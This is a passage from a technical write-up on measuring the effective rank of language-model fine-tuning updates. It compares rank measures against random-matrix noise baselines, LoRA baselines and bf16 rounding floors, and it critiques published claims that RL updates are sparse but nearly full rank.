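An update that contains something learned is more like a signal plus noise. The simplest case is a single planted direction of strength θ, added to a matrix of independent noise:

$$\Delta W=\theta\,uv^{\mathsf T}+\text{noise}$$

where u and v are vectors of length 1. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out what happens to the top singular value when the matrix is large. There is a sharp threshold. If

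$$\theta\le s(mn)^{1/4}$$

the top singular value stays at the noise edge, and the top singular vectors are unrelated to u and v. Above the threshold, one singular value separates from the rest and settles at

$$\sigma_1\approx\frac{\sqrt{(\theta^2+s^2m)(\theta^2+s^2n)}}{\theta}$$

For a square matrix, this simplifies to θ + s²n/θ. Noise always makes the observed strength larger than the true strength.

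With m = n = 1,000 and s = 1, the threshold is 31.6, half the noise edge of 63.2. A direction at the threshold has an energy of 1,000 out of a total of about a million, so one real direction can become detectable when it holds only 0.1% of the energy.

Now plant a direction of strength 200, well above the threshold. Its observed strength is 200 + 1,000/200 = 205. The total energy is 1,000,000 + 40,000, so the stable rank is 1,040,000/205², or about 25. The full set of measures is:

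| Measure | Noise alone | Noise plus one direction of strength 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count at 1% | 987 | 959 |
| Entropy effective rank | 805 | 800 |
| Energy rank at 90% | 510 | 503 |
| Participation ratio | 500 | 287 |
| Stable rank | 250 | 25 |
| Singular values above the noise edge | 0 | 1 |

The signal has rank 1, but none of the five measures comes near 1. Compared with their values for noise alone, stable rank falls by 90%, the participation ratio by 43%, and the entropy effective rank by less than 1%. The threshold count falls by 3%, but only because its cutoff is a fraction of σ1. The planted direction raises σ1 from 63 to 205, and the higher cutoff excludes 28 more of the weakest noise directions.

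The signal can hardly change the measures that depend on the tail of the singular values. Adding a rank-one matrix can move each singular value no further than its neighbours' old positions, by an interlacing rule that Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi use in their proof. At most one value can therefore leave the noise range, and the other 999 stay close to their noise-only values.

Even a low stable rank doesn't measure the number of signals. Increasing the number of planted directions of strength 200 from one to ten raises the stable rank only from 25 to 33, and lowers the participation ratio from 287 to about 100. Both measures depend on the strength of the signal, the number of real directions, the amount of noise and the size of the matrix, and a single value can't separate these effects. For example, one direction of strength 200 in a 4096-by-4096 matrix, with the same noise in each entry,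 gives a stable rank of 346 instead of 25.

The count above the noise edge gives the right answer in both examples, 1 and 10. It is a threshold count too, but the noise sets its cutoff, not the strongest direction. It still misses any signal below the detection threshold, and cutting a matrix into blocks makes this worse. For example, a direction of strength 40 spread evenly over the 1000-by-1000 matrix is just visible, with an observed strength of 65. In a 500-by-500 block, its strength is 20 and the threshold is 22.4, so the count misses it.

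It is also easier to detect a direction than to estimate it accurately. For a square matrix, the squared cosine of the angle between the true direction and the observed one is 1 − s²n/θ². With θ = 200 this is 0.975, an angle of about 9 degrees. With θ = 40 it is 0.375, or about 52 degrees. Someone who deletes or inspects the observed direction in the second case is working mostly with noise, even though the count above the edge was correct.

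### Estimating how many directions are real

In practice, s is unknown, and the number of real directions has to be estimated from the matrix. Statisticians face the same problem when they decide how many factors explain a set of survey or test scores. The psychologist John Horn proposed a method called parallel analysis in 1965. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes the steps. The analyst repeatedly simulates data with the same variances as the real data but no correlations. If the largest real eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the largest simulated ones, the analyst accepts it as a factor. The analyst then compares the second-largest real eigenvalue with the second-largest simulated ones, and so on until one fails. Horn used the mean of the simulated values instead of the 95th percentile, which is a looser test.

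Most users now shuffle the real data instead of running the simulation. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) analyses a version that shuffles each column's entries separately, which destroys any pattern shared between columns but keeps every value. The same procedure works on a weight update. In the example with one direction of strength 200, shuffling gives a top singular value of about 64.5. The update's top singular value, 205, is above that and its next, about 63, is below, so the method counts one direction.

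Parallel analysis has done well in comparisons with other classical methods. When it errs, it usually finds too many factors. *Deterministic parallel analysis* reports a comparison in which about 65% of the errors were overestimates.

Parallel analysis can also miss real directions when another one is very strong. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) discusses this effect, called shadowing. Shuffling spreads the strong direction's energy across the matrix, which raises the estimated noise edge. Suppose the 1000-by-1000 matrix contains one direction of strength 1,000 and another of strength 60. The second has an observed strength of 76.7, above the true noise edge of 63.2. But the shuffled matrices have twice the energy of the real noise and an edge of 89.5, so parallel analysis rejects it. The remedy is to remove the strongest direction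 once it has passed the test and shuffle what remains. This matters for fine-tuning, where an update may have one direction far stronger than the rest.

A formula can replace the shuffling if the noise is well behaved. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, asked which singular values to keep in order to recover the signal with the smallest squared error. For an n-by-n matrix the best cutoff is

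$$\tau=\frac{4}{\sqrt3}\,\sqrt n\,s\approx2.309\,\sqrt n\,s$$

When s is unknown, the cutoff for a square matrix is 2.858 times the median singular value. In the example, the cutoffs for known and unknown s are both 73, and each keeps one direction. For oblong matrices with known s, the coefficient on s√n is smaller. It is 1.98 when one side is twice the other, with n as the longer side.

The cutoff of 73 is about 15% above the noise edge, and the gap is deliberate. Take the direction of strength 40, with its observed strength of 65 and its angle of 52 degrees. Leaving it out costs its whole energy, 40² = 1,600. Keeping the observed version costs

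$$65^2+40^2-2\times65\times40\times0.375=3{,}875$$

which is more than twice as much, because the recovered piece points so far from the true one. The two costs are equal at a true strength of 54.8, where the observed strength is 73. Gavish and Donoho's cutoff is therefore a rule for cleaning a matrix, and as a count of real directions it is too low whenever some of them lie between 31.6 and 54.8. Someone who wants to know how many directions training produced should use the noise edge, with a small margin for chance. The higher cutoff is more suitable for choosing which directions to keep.

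### When the noise is uneven, heavy-tailed or correlated

Gavish and Donoho assume that the noise entries are independent and identically distributed, with mean zero and a finite fourth moment, which rules out frequent extreme values. They also assume that the signal has a small, fixed rank while the matrix is large. Estimating the noise from the median singular value also requires most of the directions to be noise. A LoRA update with r = 16 in a 4096-wide matrix does not meet this condition. Its median singular value, and therefore the cutoff, is zero apart from rounding.

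There is little reason to expect fine-tuning noise to be equal in every entry. Aarts, Lucini and Park (2024), in *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion*, model the randomness from training on small random batches of data. In their equations, each weight has its own noise variance, which depends on how much its gradient varies between examples. The overall level depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. They confirmed that scaling on very small networks, with 10 by 10 weight matrices, so it only suggests what might happen in a language model. Still, it implies that s changes with the training settings and that no single value suits every update.

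Uneven noise can produce a large false count. Suppose 100 rows of a 1000-by-1000 noise matrix have a standard deviation of 3, and the other 900 have a standard deviation of 1/3. The average variance is still 1, so the formula puts the noise edge at 63.2. The 100 noisier rows form a 100-by-1000 matrix with singular values from 3(√1000 − √100) ≈ 65 to 3(√1000 + √100) ≈ 125. Adding the other rows cannot lower these values. All 100 are therefore above the edge and would be counted as real directions, although the matrix contains only noise.

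Permuting within columns does not help here, since it mixes the noisy rows with the quiet ones and gives the same edge of 63.2. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020) describes a better variant of parallel analysis, which flips the sign of each entry at random. This destroys the pattern but leaves every magnitude in place. The randomised matrices then have the same noisy rows and the same singular values up to about 125, so none of the 100 directions passes. Random sign-flipping seems the safer default for weight updates.

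Extreme entries cause a different error. A matrix with a single nonzero entry of 200 is a rank-one matrix of strength 200. Adding it to the noise gives a top singular value of 205, the same as the planted direction did, and the Gavish–Donoho cutoff keeps that value. Both randomised tests reject it, because shuffling the entry or flipping its sign leaves its size unchanged. That rejection is right if the large entry was an accident rather than something the model learned, but we can't tell which from the singular values.

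The singular values have no edge when extreme entries are common enough. Martin and Mahoney consider matrices with independent entries whose probability of being near a large value x falls as 1/x^(1+μ). The Marchenko–Pastur law still describes a very large matrix when μ is above 4. When μ is below 4, the fourth moment is infinite and the largest singular values grow past any edge the law would predict.

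They are mainly interested in correlated entries, which can produce the same kind of spectrum without any extreme values. They compared the weights of trained image classifiers with the law. In LeNet5, a small 1990s network that they retrained, most of the eigenvalues of one 2450-by-500 layer fitted the law well, with a visible edge and a few clear outliers. In AlexNet, a much larger network from 2012, the first fully connected layer had no visible edge. They could not fit the second well, even after adjusting both the noise level and the assumed shape. They found similar heavy tails in nearly every large model they examined, and concluded that no size scale cleanly separates signal from noise in such matrices. In *SETOL*, a later version of the theory, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) restate that trained weights are not simply random matrices, because they encode correlations from the data.

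These results are about whole weight matrices, most of them trained with many passes through the data. An update from a short fine-tune might have a clearer edge. But if its singular values decline smoothly, the count above the edge is only the number of directions stronger than independent noise would allow, and treating everything below the edge as noise is a mistake. A small change in the assumed noise level may also change the count a lot. The simplest check is a histogram of the singular values. If there is a gap between the outliers and the rest, the count is fairly reliable.

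### A guarantee that holds for any noise

Weyl's inequality needs no assumption about how the noise is distributed. For any two matrices A and E of the same shape,

$$|\sigma_i(A+E)-\sigma_i(A)|\le\sigma_1(E)\quad\text{for every }i$$

Adding E to A can shift each singular value of A by at most the largest singular value of E. In the planted example, noise with a largest singular value of 63.2 could have moved the signal's singular value of 200 to anywhere between 136.8 and 263.2. The value rose only to 205, because independent noise doesn't tend to line up with the signal.

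If the signal A has rank r, its (r + 1)th singular value is zero, so the (r + 1)th singular value of the update A + E is at most σ1(E), the largest singular value of the noise. The number of singular values above σ1(E) therefore cannot exceed the rank of the signal, however uneven, heavy-tailed or correlated the noise is, although it may be lower. In the example with 100 noisy rows, this threshold should be about 125, and the count is correctly zero.

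σ1(E) is hard to find because training produces signal and noise together, and nobody observes E alone. The inequality is most useful for errors whose size is known separately, such as rounding errors in stored weights. The inequality also limits how much a small update can change the larger singular values of the pretrained matrix.

### The right noise baseline for LoRA

The noise values given so far don't apply to LoRA updates. A random 4096-by-4096 matrix has a stable rank of about 1,024, but the stable rank of a LoRA product BA cannot exceed r. Every LoRA update with a small r would therefore look extremely concentrated when compared with the full-matrix baseline.

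The appropriate comparison is a product BA of two random thin matrices. Let r = 8, and let B be 4096 by 8 with independent entries of standard deviation s. By the edge formula, the singular values of B lie between s(64 − 2.8) and s(64 + 2.8), so they are all within about 4.5% of 64s. B therefore acts almost like a matrix that maps 8 coordinates onto 8 perpendicular directions and multiplies them all by 64s. The transpose of A behaves the same way. The product therefore has 8 nonzero singular values that are nearly equal, so its stable rank is close to 8.

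Small differences between the singular values lower the stable rank slightly below r. For a 4096-by-4096 update, the random product has a stable rank of about 7 when r = 8, about 14 when r = 16 and about 46 when r = 64. The gap grows with r because the thin matrices become closer to square. The participation ratio and the entropy effective rank are even closer to r.

Suppose a trained LoRA update with r = 16 has a stable rank of 5. That is 0.5% of the full-matrix noise baseline but about 36% of the random-product baseline, which indicates moderate concentration. A fully fine-tuned update of the same shape with a stable rank of 100 would be at 10% of the full-matrix baseline. The LoRA update has the lower stable rank, but the fully fine-tuned update is further below noise when each is compared with the baseline for its own type of update.

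The random product shows what the measure would be if training had used all r available directions at random and about equally. It doesn't represent LoRA before training, because B usually starts at zero, so an untrained adapter has no update.

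## Checking the checkpoints and their precision first

The baselines so far assume that ΔW is the change that training made. The difference between two released checkpoints may not be that change, because training may have started from a different checkpoint, or the number format may have erased or distorted much of the change. Rank measures can look normal in either case, so a researcher has to check for both problems before computing any singular values.

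### Is the first checkpoint the parent of the second?

A simple test is the cosine between the two sets of weights, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers:

$$\cos(W,W')=\frac{\sum_{ij}W_{ij}W'_{ij}}{\|W\|_F\,\|W'\|_F}$$

Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so the cosine between a model's weight matrix and its parent's should be close to 1. If the two matrices have the same norm, the norm of their difference is √(2(1 − cos)) times that norm. A cosine of 0.995 means a difference of 10%, and a cosine of 0 means 141%. Two independent random 2,048 by 2,048 matrices typically have a cosine within about 0.0005 of zero.

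Altaf ran this test on thirteen pairs of released models. All seven pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version had a cosine of at least 0.99. But the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, had a cosine of 0.00 with the main release of its base model, over all 112 matrices. The two files don't share a random initialisation. The SFT model's true parent was the last checkpoint of a late pretraining run, which the developers had published only as a side branch. Its cosine with the SFT model is 0.995. Two sibling runs have a cosine of 0.991 with the SFT model, so by the formula above, using one of them as the base would make the update look about a third larger than it is. The model card does not explain the mismatch, and Altaf has not confirmed its cause with the maintainers.

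Stable rank did not reveal the error. It was 0.077 of the maximum for the unrelated pair, close to the 0.080 for the true update and far below the 0.336 for noise. Trained weight matrices are themselves far more concentrated than noise, and in this case the difference between two of them was too.

The norm of the difference is a useful second warning, but it isn't conclusive. The true SFT update is 9.8% of the size of the weights, while unrelated matrices of equal norm differ by 141%. However, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B does descend from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and its update is 156% of the size of the original weights because its developers trained it on much more data. The three code and maths specialists that Altaf checked had cosines between 0.20 and 0.60, which are low for a fine-tune but hundreds of times larger than chance would give.

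A high cosine doesn't rule out having subtracted the wrong checkpoint. Someone who wants to study RL in OLMo 2 1B might subtract the base model from the final model. The cosine would be close to 1 and the stable rank about 0.080, but the difference would be almost entirely the SFT update, which is over 30 times the size of the RL update. The RL update alone has a stable rank of 0.013.

### What 16-bit storage does to a small update

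Developers usually release weights in bfloat16, or bf16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring values depends on the size of the weight:

$$\text{step}=2^{\,e-7}\quad\text{for}\quad 2^e\le|w|<2^{e+1}$$

A weight of 0.02 lies between 2⁻⁶ and 2⁻⁵, so the step is 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012. The nearest available values are 0.01990, 0.02002 and 0.02014. If the weight starts at 0.02002, it has to move by more than half a step, about 0.00006, before the stored value changes.

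Training often moves weights by much less than that. RL runs commonly use a learning rate of about 0.000001, and Adam, the usual optimiser, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. Our weight would need about 61 steps in the same direction to reach the next stored value, or about 61² (roughly 3,700) if the direction were random at each step.

If the training software keeps the weights themselves in bf16, it rounds every such step away and the weight never changes. This happened in Altaf's first runs, where between 77% and 98% of the weights kept their starting values, so the apparent update was a product of rounding.

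Most RL software avoids the problem by keeping a 32-bit master copy, where small changes add up, and making a bf16 copy to run the model. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that across five models, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same.

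The two copies can behave quite differently. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, found that the bf16 copy of Qwen3-1.7B lagged 50 to 150 steps behind its master. In some runs, the saved master scored 12 to 50 percentage points lower than the bf16 copy, which had generated the training answers. A single run can therefore produce a dense ΔW from the master files and a sparse one from the bf16 files, and a paper should state which it measured.

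Rounding can also exaggerate a change. When a weight moves just over half a step, its stored value moves a full step, about twice the real change. The effect can be far larger in 8-bit files. In one common 8-bit format, the step near 0.02 is about 0.002, sixteen times the bf16 step. *Draw Once* (2026) found that about 6.2% of the weights it counted in nine released models lay exactly halfway between two 8-bit values. For those weights, an arbitrarily small update in the right direction can change the stored value by a full step.

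### Measuring how much of an update could be rounding

The most direct evidence of rounding is the share of entries in ΔW that are exactly zero, where both files store the same value. A 32-bit update from ordinary full fine-tuning has almost no such entries.

The other check is to compute a rounding floor. Altaf simulates a random rounding error of up to half a step for every weight in both checkpoints, subtracts one set of errors from the other, and takes the largest singular value of the result as the floor. By Weyl's inequality, rounding errors of that size cannot by themselves create a direction in ΔW with a larger singular value, so directions above the floor need another explanation. Directions below it may be real or may come from rounding.

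Rounding error can hide a small update. Suppose all the weights in a 2048-by-2048 matrix are about 0.02 in size. The difference between two rounding errors then has a standard deviation of 0.00005, and the noise-edge formula gives a noise floor of about 0.0045. An update with 9.8% of the norm of the weights, spread evenly over all directions, would have singular values of about 0.089, twenty times the floor. At 0.4% of the norm, they would all be about 0.0036, which is below the floor.

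The OLMo 2 stages have almost exactly these sizes:

| Update | Size relative to weights | Entries exactly zero | Directions above the floor | Threshold count at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base to instruct | 8.4% | 2% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 1.2% | 14% | 78% | 97% |
| OLMo 2 1B, base to SFT | 9.8% | 0% | not computed | 94% |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT to DPO | 0.4% | 39% | 13% | 91% |
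| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to RL | 0.3% | 52% | 3% | 92% |

Altaf did not compute a floor for the SFT stage because its base checkpoint is in 32-bit format. The RL update reaches 92% of full rank by the threshold count, but only 3% of the directions are stronger than rounding could produce. In a 2,048-wide matrix, that is about 60 of the nearly 1,900 directions counted.

The simulated floor is probably too high for small updates. It treats the two rounding errors as independent, but when a weight barely moves, both files round it to the same value and the errors cancel. If training started from the bf16 file itself, that file holds the exact starting weights, and removing their half of the simulated error would lower the floor by a factor of about 1.4. The 3% is therefore a cautious count of the directions that are certainly real, and the true share may be higher.

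Rounding affects stable rank much less because it mostly adds many weak directions. Even so, Altaf draws no conclusion about preference training from the very low stable ranks of the OLMo DPO and RL stages (0.012 and 0.013).

### The claim that RL updates are sparse but nearly full rank

These checks matter most for the claim by Mukherjee and colleagues that RL changes only a small "subnetwork" of weights, but that the updates are almost full rank. They compared released models from before and after training with seven algorithms, including DPO and several forms of RL. Across models from 7 billion parameters up to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 68.5–96.0% of weights were unchanged, compared with 6–15% after SFT. The near-full average ranks given earlier (99.2–99.8% of the maximum) come from four of these models and were reported without a cutoff.

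The unchanged share also depends on a cutoff, the tolerance of 0.00001. For weights below about 0.002, a full bf16 step is smaller than this tolerance, so the test misses real changes. In their appendix, lowering the tolerance to 0.00000001 reduces the unchanged share of Eurus-7B-KTO from 96.0% to 71.8%, and that of a maths model trained with PPO, an RL algorithm, from 80.8% to 52.5%. The share also falls by nearly 30 percentage points for two Mistral models trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO, but by less than 8 points for the other eight models in the comparison.

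*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a test equivalent to checking whether the stored bits are identical. On a different and mostly newer set of models, it found that RL left 36–92% of the weights unchanged and SFT 0.6–18.8%. RL still changed fewer weights than SFT, but the "small" subnetwork it changes can include nearly two thirds of the weights.

The near-full rank is much weaker evidence, because randomly scattered changes would give the same result. A 4096-by-4096 matrix with random values in a random 5% of its positions has about 205 nonzero entries in each row. It falls short of full rank only if a row or column is empty, or if the nonzero entries of a group of rows fall in too few columns, and about a dozen entries per row are enough to make this unlikely. The reported ranks do rule out the possibility that RL changed only 5% of the rows, since the rank could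 not then have exceeded 5% of the maximum. But they don't show whether the changes form a pattern. Stable rank could help, because it can be compared with that of the sparse random matrix, which is about a quarter of the maximum, as for any square noise matrix.

Rounding can even turn a rank-one update into a sparse one of nearly full rank. Take a 4096-by-4096 bf16 matrix whose weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, and suppose training raises every weight by 0.00003. All rows of the true update are the same, so it has rank one. For weights of magnitude 0.0078 or more, half the gap between adjacent bf16 values is at least 0.0000305, so the stored value does not change. Only the smaller weights change, about 30% of the total, and they are scattered across the matrix.

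The stored update therefore leaves 70% of the weights unchanged. With the default cutoff for 32-bit numbers, NumPy's rank function would put it at about 99% of full rank, but its stable rank is 3.3. The example shows that the published ranks are compatible with a true update of very low rank, including the nearly rank-one updates that some other work on RL reports. It doesn't show that the published ranks came from rounding, because real updates are not this uniform.

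*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) gives the same four average ranks, the same overlaps between runs and many of the same test scores, to the decimal, as the paper by Mukherjee and colleagues, but does not list that paper among its references. Readers should therefore not count Balashov's results as independent evidence. Balashov adds that the lowest rank of any single matrix was 91–96% of the maximum, and gives a rank tolerance of 0.000001. In the 2,048-wide example above, that cutoff is about 4,500 times lower than the rounding floor, so it would not filter out rounding.

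### Is the subnetwork real?

Mukherjee and colleagues' retraining experiment is better evidence for the subnetwork than its rank is. They recorded which weights changed in a training run, then repeated the run with the same data and settings but froze the weights that hadn't changed. They did this with DPO and with PRIME, an RL method that also scores intermediate reasoning steps. The retrained models did slightly better than the originals, averaging 41.9 rather than 40.3 on five reasoning tests after DPO, and scoring 72.2 rather than 69.8 on a maths test after PRIME. Within a tolerance of 0.00001, 94.0% of the retrained model's weights matched the original's for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME.

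Much of that match is automatic, because the frozen weights stayed at their starting values and the original run had barely moved them. If the runs left as many weights unchanged as the released models did (81% for DPO and 77% for PRIME), only about two thirds of the trained weights matched for DPO and three fifths for PRIME. All the weights matched within 0.0001, but at the learning rate used, a weight would take about 200 steps in one direction to move that far.

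The test scores should also be compared with those from training a random set of weights, which Mukherjee and colleagues did not do. Zhu and colleagues made this comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They used RL to train only 74% of the weights, chosen because they were small or contributed little to the strongest directions of the pretrained matrix. After 500 steps, the model averaged 58.4 on four maths tests, compared with 58.6 with all weights trainable and 56.9 with a random 74%. The choice of weights seems to matter, but because a random choice came within two points of full training, similar test scores are weak evidence that RL needs a particular subnetwork.

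The other argument is the overlap between runs. When Mukherjee and colleagues changed only the random seed, 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. The overlap stayed well above chance when they also changed the data or the algorithm. But rounding alone would produce some of this overlap, because smaller weights have smaller rounding steps and so change more easily in every run. In the rank-one example, any training that moved all the weights by 0.00003 would change the same 30% of them after rounding, whatever the model learned. It would be fairer to calculate the chance level among weights of similar size.

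Zhu and colleagues find that RL changes small weights more often than chance would predict. They argue that rounding amplifies a real preference for certain weights but does not cause it, because the training software adds up small updates in 32-bit precision. That argument isn't enough, because at a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight of 0.02 whose updates keep changing direction would probably keep its stored value through a run of several hundred steps. Their maps of the changed weights are more persuasive. In five RL runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, the changes formed the same stripes along whole rows or columns. Rounding alone would produce such stripes only if the weights in them were unusually small.

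They also rotated some weight matrices and reordered the attention heads, without changing the model's output, to test whether the pretrained model's structure causes the pattern. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. So the pattern depends on the pretrained weights, but the test doesn't separate the two explanations, because the rotation also changes which entries are small and the reordering moves the small entries.

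### What survives

The weight changes in the stored files are sparse, but this does not mean that the optimiser left most weights alone. The sparsity largely disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate. They also cite an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues in which 32-bit storage removed most of the sparsity but did not improve task performance. In Altaf's own DPO runs, with 32-bit weights, at most about one weight in 100,000 was unchanged.

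The learning rate may also explain much of the difference between RL and SFT. Miahi and Belilovsky found that rates above about 0.000005 made their RL runs unstable. Developers therefore generally use lower rates for RL than for SFT, so more of the changes stay below half a step. Mukherjee and colleagues instead attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model already produces. In their tests, SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Both explanations could be true, since training on familiar text may produce weaker or less consistent updates, but measuring the two effects separately would require runs with the same learning rate and 32-bit weights.

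For some purposes, only the stored values matter. Miahi and Belilovsky used the sparsity to send only the changed bf16 values from the training computers to those running the model, which cut the data sent by a factor of more than 100. The receiving computers ended up with exactly the same bf16 weights as if they had received the whole model.

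## Comparing an update with random matrices and with other fine-tuning

Even if a researcher has the right parent checkpoint and enough precision for ΔW to be the change that training made, whether its rank counts as high or low depends on what it is compared with. Later comparisons support the view that full fine-tuning updates are high rank, but not the view that they look much like noise. Both views came from the best-known measurement of full fine-tuning, which predates those comparisons.

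### The view that updates are high rank and noise-like

This measurement comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, which found that the updates had ranks 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA at r = 16, 64 and 256. To find out why LoRA learned less, they calculated the energy rank of the updates at eight points during full fine-tuning on code. The rank rose during training. It was higher in the feed-forward matrices than in the attention matrices, and lower in the first and last layers than in the middle ones.

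These figures come from a setting where LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and the best LoRA model solved 22.4%. After training on a much smaller set of programming questions and answers, LoRA with r = 256 matched full fine-tuning (49.8% for LoRA, 49.7% for full fine-tuning), but the researchers did not measure the rank of those updates.

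Biderman and colleagues also wrote that there is "nothing extraordinary about the full finetuning spectra", because adding weak random noise to a weight matrix gives a similar spectrum. To demonstrate this, they compared the singular values of A with those of A + 0.1B, where A and B are random matrices. A + 0.1B is itself a random matrix with entries typically about 0.5% larger than A's, so the two spectra had to match closely. The test shows that a small change hardly affects the singular values of the matrix it is added to, but not that a real update resembles noise, because neither matrix came from training.

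Their energy ranks are more informative when compared with a noise baseline. A 4096-by-4096 noise matrix needs about 2,090 directions to hold 90% of its energy. The one attention update they examined closely needed about 2,000, which is within 5% of the noise value. If a typical LoRA rank is 16, "10 to 100 times" that rank means 160 to 1,600 directions. That range is high for LoRA but below the noise value, so it can be described as both "far from low rank" and "more concentrated than noise".

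*Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) used a stricter count, the rank of each update, for two released instruction-tuned models, gemma-2b-it and mistral-7b-it. Nearly every update had full rank or close to it. The exception was the embedding matrix of gemma-2b-it, whose update had a rank of only 97. An embedding matrix stores one row of numbers per token, and the rank of an update can't exceed the number of rows that changed, so the low rank may only mean that training changed the rows of few tokens.

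Ryu, Seo and Yoo had already reached the opposite conclusion in *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals* (2023). They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on standard language-understanding tasks and plotted the singular values of the updates during training, alongside curves for the pretrained weights and for random matrices under the Marchenko–Pastur law. The updates' singular values soon decayed faster than either reference curve, and they described the updates as low rank.

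Part of the disagreement comes from how each group drew its graph. Ryu and colleagues divided every singular value by the largest, so one strong direction lowers the rest of the curve. In the earlier example of one planted direction of strength 200, every point after the first would be below 0.31, although the other 999 directions are noise and the energy rank is almost the same as for noise alone.

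The amount of training probably matters too. When Ryu and colleagues kept only eight directions of each update, accuracy fell by about six percentage points on MNLI and QQP, but by less than one point on SST-2, a sentiment task. Training on MNLI and QQP took about 37 times as long as on the other tasks, and the researchers suspected that this made the updates larger. Biderman and colleagues trained for far longer still, on billions of tokens.

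### One update under five measures

Altaf compared the measures directly by applying all of them to the same updates and to noise. The experiments used two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, and trained all the weights except the embeddings. The SFT runs used 10,000 instruction examples for three epochs (passes through the data), or a little over five million tokens in total. Noise again means the difference between two random initialisations of the model. These are the results for the SFT update of Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged over 168 matrices and given as fractions of the maximum rank:

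| Measure | SFT update | Noise | Gap below noise | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count at 1% | 0.973 | 0.996 | 2% | 0.976 |
| Entropy effective rank | 0.816 | 0.928 | 12% | 0.846 |
| Energy rank at 90% | 0.541 | 0.716 | 24% | 0.590 |
| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.754 | 49% | 0.537 |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.436 | 78% | 0.178 |

On SmolLM2-360M the gaps follow the same order but are larger, from 5% for the threshold count to 93% for stable rank.

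Altaf first looked at only the top row and thought the update was close to noise. Altaf would have had a different impression with a cutoff of 10% of σ1, where the count is 0.787 for the update and 0.964 for noise, a gap of 18%.

This update is both "high rank" and "concentrated", because the two terms describe different parts of it. Its strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy, about seven times the share held by the strongest direction in noise. Other directions are also strong, so removing the top one raises the stable rank only to 0.126, compared with 0.440 for noise. After these strong directions, the singular values decline slowly through a long tail of weak ones, which together hold most of the energy. The threshold count includes nearly all of this tail, while stable rank reflects only the top direction. Reproducing the whole update requires storing much of the tail, but a study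 of what distinguishes the update from noise can start with the strongest directions.

Altaf calculated the gap across the Rényi family and found that it grows with the order and levels off at about order 8. Any matrix with a stronger head than noise would show this pattern, so the gap's steady growth down the table isn't a discovery in itself. Because the gap depends on the order, a researcher can get one of almost any size between 2% and 78% by choosing the measure.

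The slow growth of stable rank that Awofeso and colleagues saw in LoRA updates should also be compared with noise. When r equals the layer's full width, B and A are both large square matrices, and a random product BA has a stable rank of only about 15% of r. Some of the slow growth would therefore occur without any learning.

### Is the tail just noise?

If the head contains what the model learned and the tail is random, the number of strong directions is the update's true rank. Abro and Tahir (2026) make this assumption in *Spectral Unforgetting*. They fine-tuned two models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on seven tasks and removed the components of each update with singular values below the Gavish–Donoho cutoff, hoping to restore abilities that fine-tuning had damaged. They show the whole spectrum of the update to one 8192-by-3072 feed-forward matrix of Llama-3.2-3B. Thirty singular values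 are above the cutoff, and the other 3,042 are at or below the noise edge.

A sharp gap like this is good evidence that the 30 directions are not noise, but the evidence that the remaining directions, the tail, are noise is weaker. Abro and Tahir measured the fit as 100% minus the largest vertical distance between the cumulative distribution of the singular values and the one that the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts. The tail scored 94.0%, a distance of 0.06. For 3,000 independent draws from the predicted distribution, a distance above 0.025 would occur less than 5% of the time, and the distance for a random matrix should be even smaller because its singular values are spaced more evenly than independent draws. Deleting the 30 directions could account for at most 0.01 of the 0.06. The tail is therefore close to noise in shape but distinguishable from it. The score also hardly depends on the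 30 strong directions, since the complete update, which includes them, scored 93.1%.

A poor fit doesn't prove that the tail is useful, since uneven noise would also depart from the law. Only running the model without the tail can show whether it matters.

### Thirteen released updates

Altaf's own training runs were short and the models small, so Altaf also measured thirteen pairs of released models of up to 8 billion parameters. Seven are a base model and its instruction-tuned version, three are the successive stages of OLMo 2 1B, and three are specialists in code or mathematics. By the threshold count, all thirteen updates are between 91% and 99% of full rank. Their stable ranks are much more varied:

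| Update | Size relative to weights | Stable rank | Noise | Times below noise | Directions above noise edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M, instruct | 8.1% | 0.086 | 0.354 | 4.1 | 30 |
| SmolLM2-360M, instruct | 7.6% | 0.039 | 0.356 | 9.1 | 46 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, instruct | 6.2% | 0.075 | 0.336 | 4.5 | 140 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruct | 7.8% | 0.280 | 0.434 | 1.6 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruct | 1.2% | 0.051 | 0.432 | 8.5 | 100 |
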